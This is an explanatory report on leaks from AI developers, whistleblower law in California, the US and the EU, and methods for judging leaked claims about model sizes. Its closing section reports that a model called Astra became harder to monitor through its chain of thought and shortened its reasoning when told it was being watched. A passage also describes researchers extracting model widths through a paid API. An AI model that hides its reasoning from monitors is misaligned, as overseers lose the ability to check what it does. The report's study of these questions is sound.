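A case at Google is much clearer. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, published conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, because he believed it was sentient. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies. Lemoine was open about this, writing that Google might call it sharing proprietary property but that he called it sharing a discussion with a co-worker. The public could read the transcripts, so nobody had to rely on Google's word that he had disclosed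 something. They showed how the model performed but revealed little about how Google had built it.

In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted on X a personal ranking of AI models for programming that placed the forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, because it revealed that Grok 3 existed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had already spoken about Grok 3 publicly. De Kraker resigned instead of deleting the post. Although xAI did not dismiss him, the case shows that an employer can treat information as a leak even when it is already public.

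### What a dismissal proves

For most of these cases, outsiders cannot establish what the employee disclosed:

| Case | Person identified? | Content of the alleged leak | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Yes | Conversations with an unreleased model | The transcripts he published |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | A planning document, by his account | His own statement that he shared it; he disputes that it was confidential |
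| Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Not stated | None public |
| About 20 employees, Meta, 2025 | No | Not stated | None public |
| De Kraker, xAI, 2025 (resigned) | Yes | The existence of Grok 3 | His post; Musk had already mentioned the model |
| Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Not stated; he says OpenAI cited his communication with METR | None public; he denies leaking |
| Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Not stated; he says OpenAI cited his contacts with safety organisations | None public; he denies leaking |
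| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Not stated; she says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email | None public; she denies sharing any contents |

Apart from De Kraker's, which ended in resignation, Lemoine's case is the only one in which the person's name, what they disclosed and the evidence for it are all public. Lemoine published under his own name, which someone trying to avoid dismissal would be unlikely to do. The best-documented dismissals may therefore be the least typical of leaking in general.

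Criminal charges usually give outsiders more information than a dismissal does. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. These are still allegations, and the charge does not establish that any technical secret leaked. But prosecutors have to describe the alleged acts in court documents, and the defence can challenge them. OpenAI has not published a comparable description of what Korbak, Balesni or Wang did.

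Changes in the number of dismissals are also hard to interpret. Imagine a developer with 40 leaks in a year, whose security team finds the source of four. The company dismisses two of those people, and the press reports one dismissal. The next year the company doubles the size of its security team, finds the source of eight out of another 40 leaks and dismisses four people, and the press reports two of the dismissals. Outsiders would see dismissals double although employees had leaked no more often. The count would also rise if the company began to dismiss people for conduct it used to tolerate, as the three OpenAI researchers believe happened to them.

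Of the technical disclosures to reporters and analysts since 2023, including GPT-4's design, the size of PaLM 2 and the Q* project, only the Astra report has a publicly known connection to a dismissal. OpenAI has not announced that it found the source of that report. It may have had many people to consider, since OpenAI employees with access to the source code could see technical details of many projects outside their own work, according to an NDTV report relayed by UA.News. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive developments in separate repositories with strict access controls.

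Dismissals and leaks also need separate counts, because one employee can leak several times and a company can dismiss several people while investigating a single article. The Astra report already counts as one leak from an unidentified source. Adding the three dismissals would raise the count to four, although OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three researchers leaked anything.

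## Whistleblower channels and how far they cover technical information

A protected disclosure is not a leak, even if it contains technical secrets. Protection depends on who makes the report, what they believe is wrong and whom they tell. In the United States, an employee with evidence of a false safety claim may have strong protection if they take it to a manager or a public authority, but usually has none if they take it to a journalist.

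### The disputes of 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. A non-disparagement agreement like this goes further than a confidentiality agreement, because someone can break it by stating an opinion or repeating a public fact. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the Vox report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

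Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

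The signatories asked for an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try such a process first once it existed. But if the process failed, they wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks. A company that agreed to this last request would permit some disclosures that now count as leaks.

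OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter had more effect on legislation. A California State Assembly analysis quoted it to explain the purpose of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 but signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower payments. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. It published the policy later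 that year. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had criticised OpenAI over the complaint, introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

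Because companies keep their training compute secret, outsiders often can't tell which companies SB 53 covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the true number may have been higher. If the leaked figures for GPT-4's design are right, its training compute was about a fifth of the law's threshold.

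Most employees depend on California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected violations in any industry. SB 53 expanded what employees can report under that law by placing new duties on frontier developers. For example, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this rule can now report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

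SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a danger that breaks no law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high threshold for such a risk. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

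- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can take such a report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety organisations.

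Large frontier developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It must not share a report with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

LawAI identifies several weaknesses. Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read "covered employee". The term could cover only a small safety team, or everyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. Developers often hire contractors to test models, but contractors have no protection unless a court treats them as employees. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill in its last weeks, according to the California State Assembly. Employees need only good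 faith to use the anonymous process, but they need reasonable cause to claim protection if the company identifies them and retaliates.

The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat. Once the employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters because outsiders can seldom establish an employer's motive. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation.

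SB 53 allows a covered employee to tell the state in detail how a model works, if the details are evidence of the danger being reported. California exempts whistleblower reports under the law from public-records requests. Officials may forward them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

The law is much less useful as a source of data on leaks, because developers have to report the theft of model weights to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an insider gave a rival a complete copy of a model and no one was hurt, this rule would not require the developer to report it. Earlier versions of the law had no such condition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

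### American law outside California

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued OpenAI, also protects whistleblowers. Nobody can be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal.

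This immunity applies to contractors as well as employees, and it covers any kind of technical secret, including source code. It has three limits that matter for AI developers: it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the person who made the report, and it doesn't permit anyone to break into systems or files to find evidence.

Other federal protections depend on what the employee reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud. That could help a Google or Meta employee who believes the company misled investors about a model. It could also help Anthropic's staff if the company completes its planned share sale.

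New York has a broader general law than California. It protects employees, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. LawAI says a danger to one person can be enough. Employees must normally try to notify their employer before going to a public body. Illinois added a similar protection for reports of danger to its own whistleblower law in January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. Neither New York nor Illinois treats a newspaper as a public body.

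### The federal bill

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI workers, including former employees and independent contractors, the same basic protection in every state. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

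The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, even if nothing had leaked. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members about theft by foreign governments would have been on a covered subject. But the bill would protect internal reports only if they went to a supervisor or to someone else working for the company with power to act, so a court might still have had to decide whether the board members counted as working for the company.

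Outside the company, employees could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Justice Department and any member or committee of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would be reinstated and receive twice the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

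The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants Congress to remove the bill's words about a failure to respond. With them, an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could answer that it had responded appropriately. AIWI also wants the bill to cover violations of state law, because states are writing AI rules faster than Congress. As drafted, the bill would not clearly cover a report that a developer had broken only California's SB 53.

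Congress had not passed the bill by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some House members have a wider plan that would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the plan's bills had reached the House floor. Depending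 on the final wording, such a plan could remove some of the protection SB 53 gives employees, unless Congress replaced that protection.

### The European channel

In November 2025, the European Commission opened a tool for reporting violations of the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can send reports and documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

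The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum rules for protecting whistleblowers against retaliation in all member states, but it has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, eight months after the reporting tool opened. Until then, anyone who used the tool had to rely on the Commission to keep their identity confidential.

The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors' staff, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, and in some cases a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. They can report to their employer or directly to the authorities, who normally have to give feedback within three months. The directive encourages them to try the employer first if they think it can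 deal with the breach and won't retaliate.

European law also protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and got no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent. It protects them too if reporting to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains that they have a defence even against a trade secrets claim, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

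Few employees of American developers can count on European protection from retaliation. According to a guide by AIWI, this protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco may be able to use the reporting tool but have no European protection against dismissal. American immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to a foreign authority.

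### An example: a misreported test result

Suppose Larkmoor, a fictional developer in California, publishes a safety report before releasing a model. According to the report, the model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 2 of 50 tests. An engineer who ran the tests has logs that show useful help in 14 of them. She believes managers changed the figure to avoid delaying the release.

If Larkmoor is large enough to fall under SB 53, she doesn't have to prove that the model could kill more than 50 people. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would itself be a violation, so the older California law protects her even if she isn't a covered employee. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she would still be protected if Larkmoor turned out to have excluded 12 tests for a sound technical reason.

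The law treats the possible recipients very differently:

| Recipient | California law | Federal bill, if passed | Federal trade secret immunity | EU directive, if it covers her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected | Not needed | Protected |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected if federal law is also at issue, or Larkmoor has mishandled a serious danger | Yes, in confidence | Not an EU channel |
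| Federal agency | Protected | Same conditions | Yes, in confidence | Not an EU channel |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Same conditions | Probably, in confidence | Not an EU channel |
| Her own lawyer | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, in confidence | Not listed |
| European Commission's AI Office | Unclear | Unclear | No | Protected if the AI Act is at issue |
| Outside safety organisation | Not listed | Not listed | No | Not listed |
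| Journalist | Not protected | Not protected | No | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |

She needs the test logs, the scoring rules and Larkmoor's published figure to support her claim. These include technical secrets, since Larkmoor has not released the full results, but an investigator could not check her claim without them.

If she also posted the model's architecture online, including its parameter count and number of layers, probably none of the American laws would protect that disclosure. The public is not a permitted recipient, and the trade secret immunity requires her to disclose in confidence. Even if she had met the EU directive's conditions for going public, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that publishing the architecture was necessary to reveal the breach, and the number of layers does not help show that Larkmoor changed 14 to 2.

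In other cases, a model's architecture can be necessary evidence. If Larkmoor had told the state that people could read all of its model's reasoning, but the model did much of that reasoning in internal loops, the design would show why the statement was false. An employee could describe the design to the Attorney General in confidence, but American law would still not protect her if she gave it to a reporter.

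Many safety researchers also talk to outside organisations as part of their work. None of these American laws lists such an organisation as a recipient, so a researcher needs the company's permission to share test results with one. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said the company had cited the way he communicated with METR.

### What the companies promise

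OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy gives employees a hotline they can use anonymously, forbids retaliation and recognises their right to report to government agencies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

Anthropic made narrower commitments in the October 2024 version of its safety policy. Staff could anonymously report violations of the policy to a designated officer. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. It had used some such clauses, and in July 2024 a co-founder said that people who had signed them were free to discuss safety. Google and Meta forbid retaliation for reporting misconduct in codes of conduct that cover their whole businesses,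 not AI risks in particular.

SB 53 requires a large developer to tell its covered employees about their rights, but doesn't require it to publish its internal reporting procedure. Outsiders therefore can't compare how independently the companies investigate reports, or check whether a contractor can use the process. None of these promises lets an employee give technical secrets to the press.

### How often employees use the channels

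California has not yet published any figures for reports under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of anonymous, combined information about the reports the office has reviewed. A separate summary from the state's emergency services office will cover safety incidents. The European Commission's description of its whistleblower tool doesn't include the number of reports received, and neither do the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

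The California Attorney General's summary will cover only reports that the office has reviewed, so it will leave out those that companies handled internally. A low number of reports could mean that employees saw few dangers, solved most problems inside the company, or did not trust the channel. The summary also won't show how many reports contained technical secrets.

### Whether channels reduce leaks

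Supporters expect good channels to prevent some leaks, because they think employees go to reporters mainly when nobody inside will listen or when complaining to a manager could get them fired. LawAI argues that anonymous internal reporting lets a company fix a problem quickly without involving outsiders. The "right to warn" signatories agreed to use a proper process before going public.

The objection to new protections is that each one increases the amount of confidential information that can lawfully leave a company and the number of people who hold it. The federal bill would let an employee report to any member of Congress. Anthropic's draft bill leaked while the company was circulating it in Congress, which suggests that a technical document might leak too. Even an internal report can become news, as the reported letter to OpenAI's board about Q* did.

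Both effects can happen together. In a hypothetical year, ten employees believe they have seen a serious danger. Without a trusted channel, three tell a reporter and seven stay silent. With a trusted channel, six use it, one tells a reporter and three stay silent. Leaks fall from three to one, while total disclosures rise from three to seven. The channel will look like a success to someone counting unauthorised disclosures, but a failure to a company that worries about any information leaving its control.

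Whistleblower channels probably have a modest effect on the total number of technical leaks, because most known cases don't look like warnings. Nothing suggests that the people who revealed the size of GPT-4 or PaLM 2 were trying to report a danger, so a better hotline would not have stopped them. The Astra report is more plausibly a warning, since its subject alarmed safety researchers. It appeared eight months after SB 53 took effect, but the source may have had another motive, may have tried an internal channel first, or may have thought that a hard-to-read model did not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

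The best evidence from other industries is indirect. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal whistleblowing systems at American companies and found in 2020 that heavier use was associated with fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. They didn't measure leaks, and well-run companies may both attract more reports and commit fewer offences. Employees also have to trust a channel before they will use it instead of calling a reporter. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers OpenAI dismissed feared that its handling of their case had discouraged open disagreement about safety, while OpenAI says it encourages such debate.

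## How to check whether a leaked claim is true

Most people meet a leaked claim second-hand, as a number in someone else's article, with no document attached and no name behind it. They can still work out a good deal about whether to believe it. It helps to split the report into separate statements first, because a source can be right about a model's size and wrong about its training data. Each statement can then go through six checks:

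1. Find the first source. Follow the links back until an article cites a person or a document instead of another article.
2. Ask whether that source could have known. An engineer on the project could, while a commentator must have heard it from someone. Nobody can know the size of a model that its developer hasn't designed yet.
3. Test whether later reports are independent. Two reporters with different sources are worth more than fifty articles that cite one of them.
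4. Compare the claim with physical and economic limits, such as how fast the model writes, what the developer charges and which chips it uses.
5. Look for documents, disclosures by partners and first-party confirmation, which is a statement or document from the developer that bears out the claim.
6. Read any denial closely and list what it leaves undenied.

The early checks are quick, and tracing an article's links often ends the inquiry within minutes. First-party confirmation is the strongest evidence, but it may come years later or never. For example, Pachocki revealed in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that an OpenAI project called RLSlow had produced results in mid-2023 that convinced him the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. Press reports about Q* in November 2023 had described progress on reasoning at OpenAI, and the essay confirmed that part nearly three years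 later. The matching dates don't show that RLSlow and Q* were the same project.

### A rumour and a withdrawn paper

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, many people expected it to have 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3. A popular picture showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside a huge circle for GPT-4. In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the picture came from a talk Fridman had given around the time of GPT-3's release. In the talk, he compared language models with the human brain, which has something like 100 trillion connections, and loosely used the name GPT-4 for a later model of that size. Someone then shared the slide without the explanation.

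The same number also seemed to have a source close to OpenAI. In August 2021 Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, who said he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Feldman may well have had such conversations, but he expected the model to be several years away, so at best he knew what OpenAI hoped to build.

Altman called the picture "complete bullshit" in an interview in January 2023. He clearly denied that one number, but he did not rule out any other size, including 1.8 trillion.

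A Microsoft paper misled people in a different way. In October 2023, the company's researchers posted *CodeFusion*, a paper on generating computer code, with a table that listed GPT-3.5 Turbo as having 20 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran its models for customers, so many readers took the figure for an accidental disclosure. The researchers soon withdrew the paper, explaining that they had no direct knowledge of the figure and had taken it from a Forbes article without citing it.

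Microsoft's name on the paper had persuaded readers that the source could have known the figure, and without a citation, few of them could have traced it to the article it came from. The withdrawal doesn't prove the figure wrong, but the paper is no better evidence for it than that article.

### Corroboration and repetition

A short calculation shows how much it matters whether a second report is independent. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true before seeing any further evidence. This starting estimate is the prior. The strength of new evidence is its likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To combine the two, the reader turns the prior into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability. The prior odds are

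0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

Now a second reporter, with different sources, arrives at the same figure. If that would happen 60% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 6:

0.43 × 6 ≈ 2.57, and 2.57 / (1 + 2.57) ≈ 72%.

If the second report mostly repeats the first, it would probably have appeared either way. With chances of 60% and 50%, the ratio is only 1.2:

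0.43 × 1.2 ≈ 0.51, and 0.51 / (1 + 0.51) ≈ 34%.

The ratio for a repeated story is a little above 1 because the second outlet may have checked something before publishing. A reader who mistook three copies for three independent reports would multiply the odds by 6 three times and be 99% sure of a claim that deserved less than half that confidence. The estimate stays at the prior when a claim has no corroboration, as with the claim that a tester resold access to Anthropic's "Oceanus".

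These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for leaks from AI developers. The gap between 72% and 34% depends on the numbers chosen, but a copy is always weaker evidence than a separate source.

### GPT-4's size

The claim that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters has no known first source. George Hotz and SemiAnalysis both published it in the summer of 2023, and neither had worked on the model. Their totals agree closely, at 1.76 and 1.78 trillion. SemiAnalysis probably didn't copy Hotz, because it didn't repeat his claim that the model has eight experts.

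The two accounts may still come from the same source. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the two experts that process each token have 222 billion parameters in total, and Hotz said that each of his eight models had 220 billion. He may have heard a garbled description of the same design, in which each pair of experts had become one large expert. In that case, both accounts came from a single description circulating in the industry, and if it was wrong, so are they. Their agreement would then be stronger evidence than if one had copied the other, but weaker than two independent reports. Semafor had also reported a different size, 1 trillion parameters, in March 2023.

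Speed provides a separate test, because anyone could time GPT-4's answers. Patel and Wong used it to argue that most of the model must be idle at any moment, and the same reasoning can test specific designs. They reported that OpenAI ran GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100 chips, and the eight that shared the work of each layer could read about 16 terabytes a second from memory. At two bytes per parameter, that limits how fast each possible design could write for one user:

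| Design | Data read per token | Fastest possible writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 222 billion used for each token | 0.44 terabytes | 36 tokens a second |
| 1.8 trillion parameters, all used | 3.6 terabytes | 4 tokens a second |
| 100 trillion parameters, all used | 200 terabytes | 1 token every 12.5 seconds |

Patel and Wong put average reading speed at about eight tokens a second, and GPT-4 generated text at least that fast. Both dense designs would have been too slow. OpenAI could have made them a few times faster by using more chips per layer or rounding the weights, but a dense 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed a far larger speedup. Patel and Wong put the practical limit at around 300 billion parameters per token even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, and 222 billion is below that limit.

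However, speed can't be used to estimate the number of idle experts. A model with 222 billion active parameters and 10 trillion idle ones could write just as fast, so the test is much stronger evidence that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts than it is for the claimed total number of parameters. Memory sets a looser limit on the total. The 128 chips in SemiAnalysis's account could hold up to about 10 terabytes, enough for 1.8 trillion parameters but far too little for 100 trillion. But the chip count and the parameter count come from the same report, so the fit mainly shows that the report is internally consistent.

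Readers can test SemiAnalysis's cost estimate of $63 million in a similar way. An A100 running at about a third of its peak speed does around 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations implied by the leaked design would take about 47 million chip-hours. The estimate therefore implies a price of about $1.30 per chip-hour, which is believable for a very large customer. But the figures would also agree if an analyst had simply calculated the cost from the parameter count.

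#### Nvidia's slide

Nvidia provided the next evidence at its annual conference in March 2024, eight months after the SemiAnalysis report. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts) of 1.8 trillion parameters at the top of the scale. According to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024), many viewers took it for OpenAI's model. Huang also said in the speech that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, named GPT-4 in a post on X, writing that 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips could train it in 90 days.

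Nvidia was in a position to know the number because it supplied OpenAI's chips. But it could also have picked the best-known public number to show how fast its new hardware was, and neither Huang nor Fan gave a source. Windows Report suggests that Fan may have confirmed the number and mentions that he was OpenAI's first intern. However, his internship ended years before GPT-4, and he was promoting his current employer's product. The article also says the slide might show a later model. A partner's statement like this deserves more weight than another news story but less than a new source who explains how they know.

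Other appearances of the number add almost no evidence that it is correct. *MEDEC*, a 2024 paper on errors in medical notes co-written by Microsoft researchers, lists GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters and presents such figures as estimates. That is exactly Hotz's 8 × 220 billion, which suggests the figure came from his claim.

OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied GPT-4's reported size when Windows Report wrote about it in 2024, and it isn't known to have done so since. Its silence isn't evidence either way, because OpenAI has the same reason to keep quiet whether the figure is right or wrong. The nearest thing to an official number is Altman's reply at an MIT event in April 2023, when he was asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train and said it was more than that. SemiAnalysis's lower estimate could still be right if it covers only the final training run and Altman was including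 the experiments before it.

On this evidence, a total near 1.8 trillion parameters is more likely right than wrong. The 16 experts, 120 layers and 13 trillion training tokens are less certain, because those figures come from SemiAnalysis alone.

### What outsiders can measure

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's design directly. The last step of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token it might write next. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and researchers can sometimes calculate it from the scores. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on OpenAI's ordinary paid service to establish that two of its small models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but kept it private at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google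 changed their services to make such measurements harder.

Another group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo the same month: a width of about 4,096. For an ordinary dense model, width and number of layers together give the approximate size:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the published 175 billion. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the measured width of 4,096 and the 32 layers typical of models that wide, it gives about 6 billion. A dense model of that width would need about 100 layers to reach the 20 billion parameters stated in Microsoft's withdrawn paper. The measurement is therefore evidence against that figure, unless GPT-3.5 Turbo was a mixture of experts, which can have more parameters without being wider.

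Price and speed give rougher estimates. In December 2024 Epoch AI used them to estimate that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Epoch warned that either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. A price includes an unknown profit margin, and speed depends on the hardware and on how many customers share it. Performance is an even weaker guide to size. The 2023 estimate based on GPT-4's published error chart was 17 trillion parameters, more than nine times the leaked figure.

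None of these methods can check a claim about training data or how a developer tuned a model. For such claims, outsiders depend on documents and what the developer chooses to say.

### Astra's architecture

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth, sending data through some of its layers more than once, comes from a better source. According to The Information's article, its source had knowledge of Astra's development, and so could have known whether the claim was true. But nobody else is known to have reported it independently, and nearly everything written about it since goes back to that article.

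Copying also introduced errors. The Argentine news site Infobae says Pachocki remarked that this could be the worst development for AI safety so far. The remark actually came from Ryan Greenblatt, a critic outside OpenAI, in a post that Hashim links to. Anyone who read only Infobae would think that OpenAI's chief scientist had confirmed the claim and condemned it.

Writers with the same evidence also differ in how certain they sound. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" six days after OpenAI released the model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, written after the October dismissals, states as fact that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra. OpenAI isn't known to have said anything between the two articles that would justify the greater certainty.

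The economic check supports the claim only slightly. Looping saves memory, which gave OpenAI a reason to use it, but every other developer had the same reason.

#### Reading Pachocki's reply

Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out a model that reasons through thousands of hidden steps before writing a word. It doesn't settle whether Astra is a looped model or an ordinary one with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4, because the statement would be true of either. He also didn't say how many layers repeat, if any do, or how the design affects readability.

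The wording of Pachocki's reply suggests that the report was true, although the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 introduced the reply as a refutation of a rumour. If the report had been false, Pachocki could have written that Astra doesn't use recurrent depth. That would have revealed very little, and he had strong reasons to say it because safety researchers were accusing OpenAI of crossing a line. An evasive reply from someone with a motive to deny a claim is evidence for it, though a scientist wary of discussing any unpublished design might have answered the same way.

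#### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed the drop in monitorability that worried people. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, reports that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by Understanding AI. In one of OpenAI's tests, according to Infobae, Astra shortened its chain of thought when testers merely told it that someone was monitoring it. The card has nearly 30 pages on how well people can monitor Astra and about one on its data and training.

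An outside test that Understanding AI cites points the same way. It found that Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 10% of such tasks, odds 8.6 times as high would mean that Astra solved about 49%. Looping would produce this kind of gain, but greater general ability might too.

Raschka thought the model's greater ability was the likelier explanation. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which introduces a Chinese translation of his article, he argued that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. He pointed to two models in OpenAI's previous family: Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. He saw no evidence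 that looping had caused the decline. The site's summary overstated this as a claim that architecture had nothing to do with it. Infobae reported that Tomek Korbak, then still at OpenAI, also attributed the decline more to rising intelligence than to architecture.

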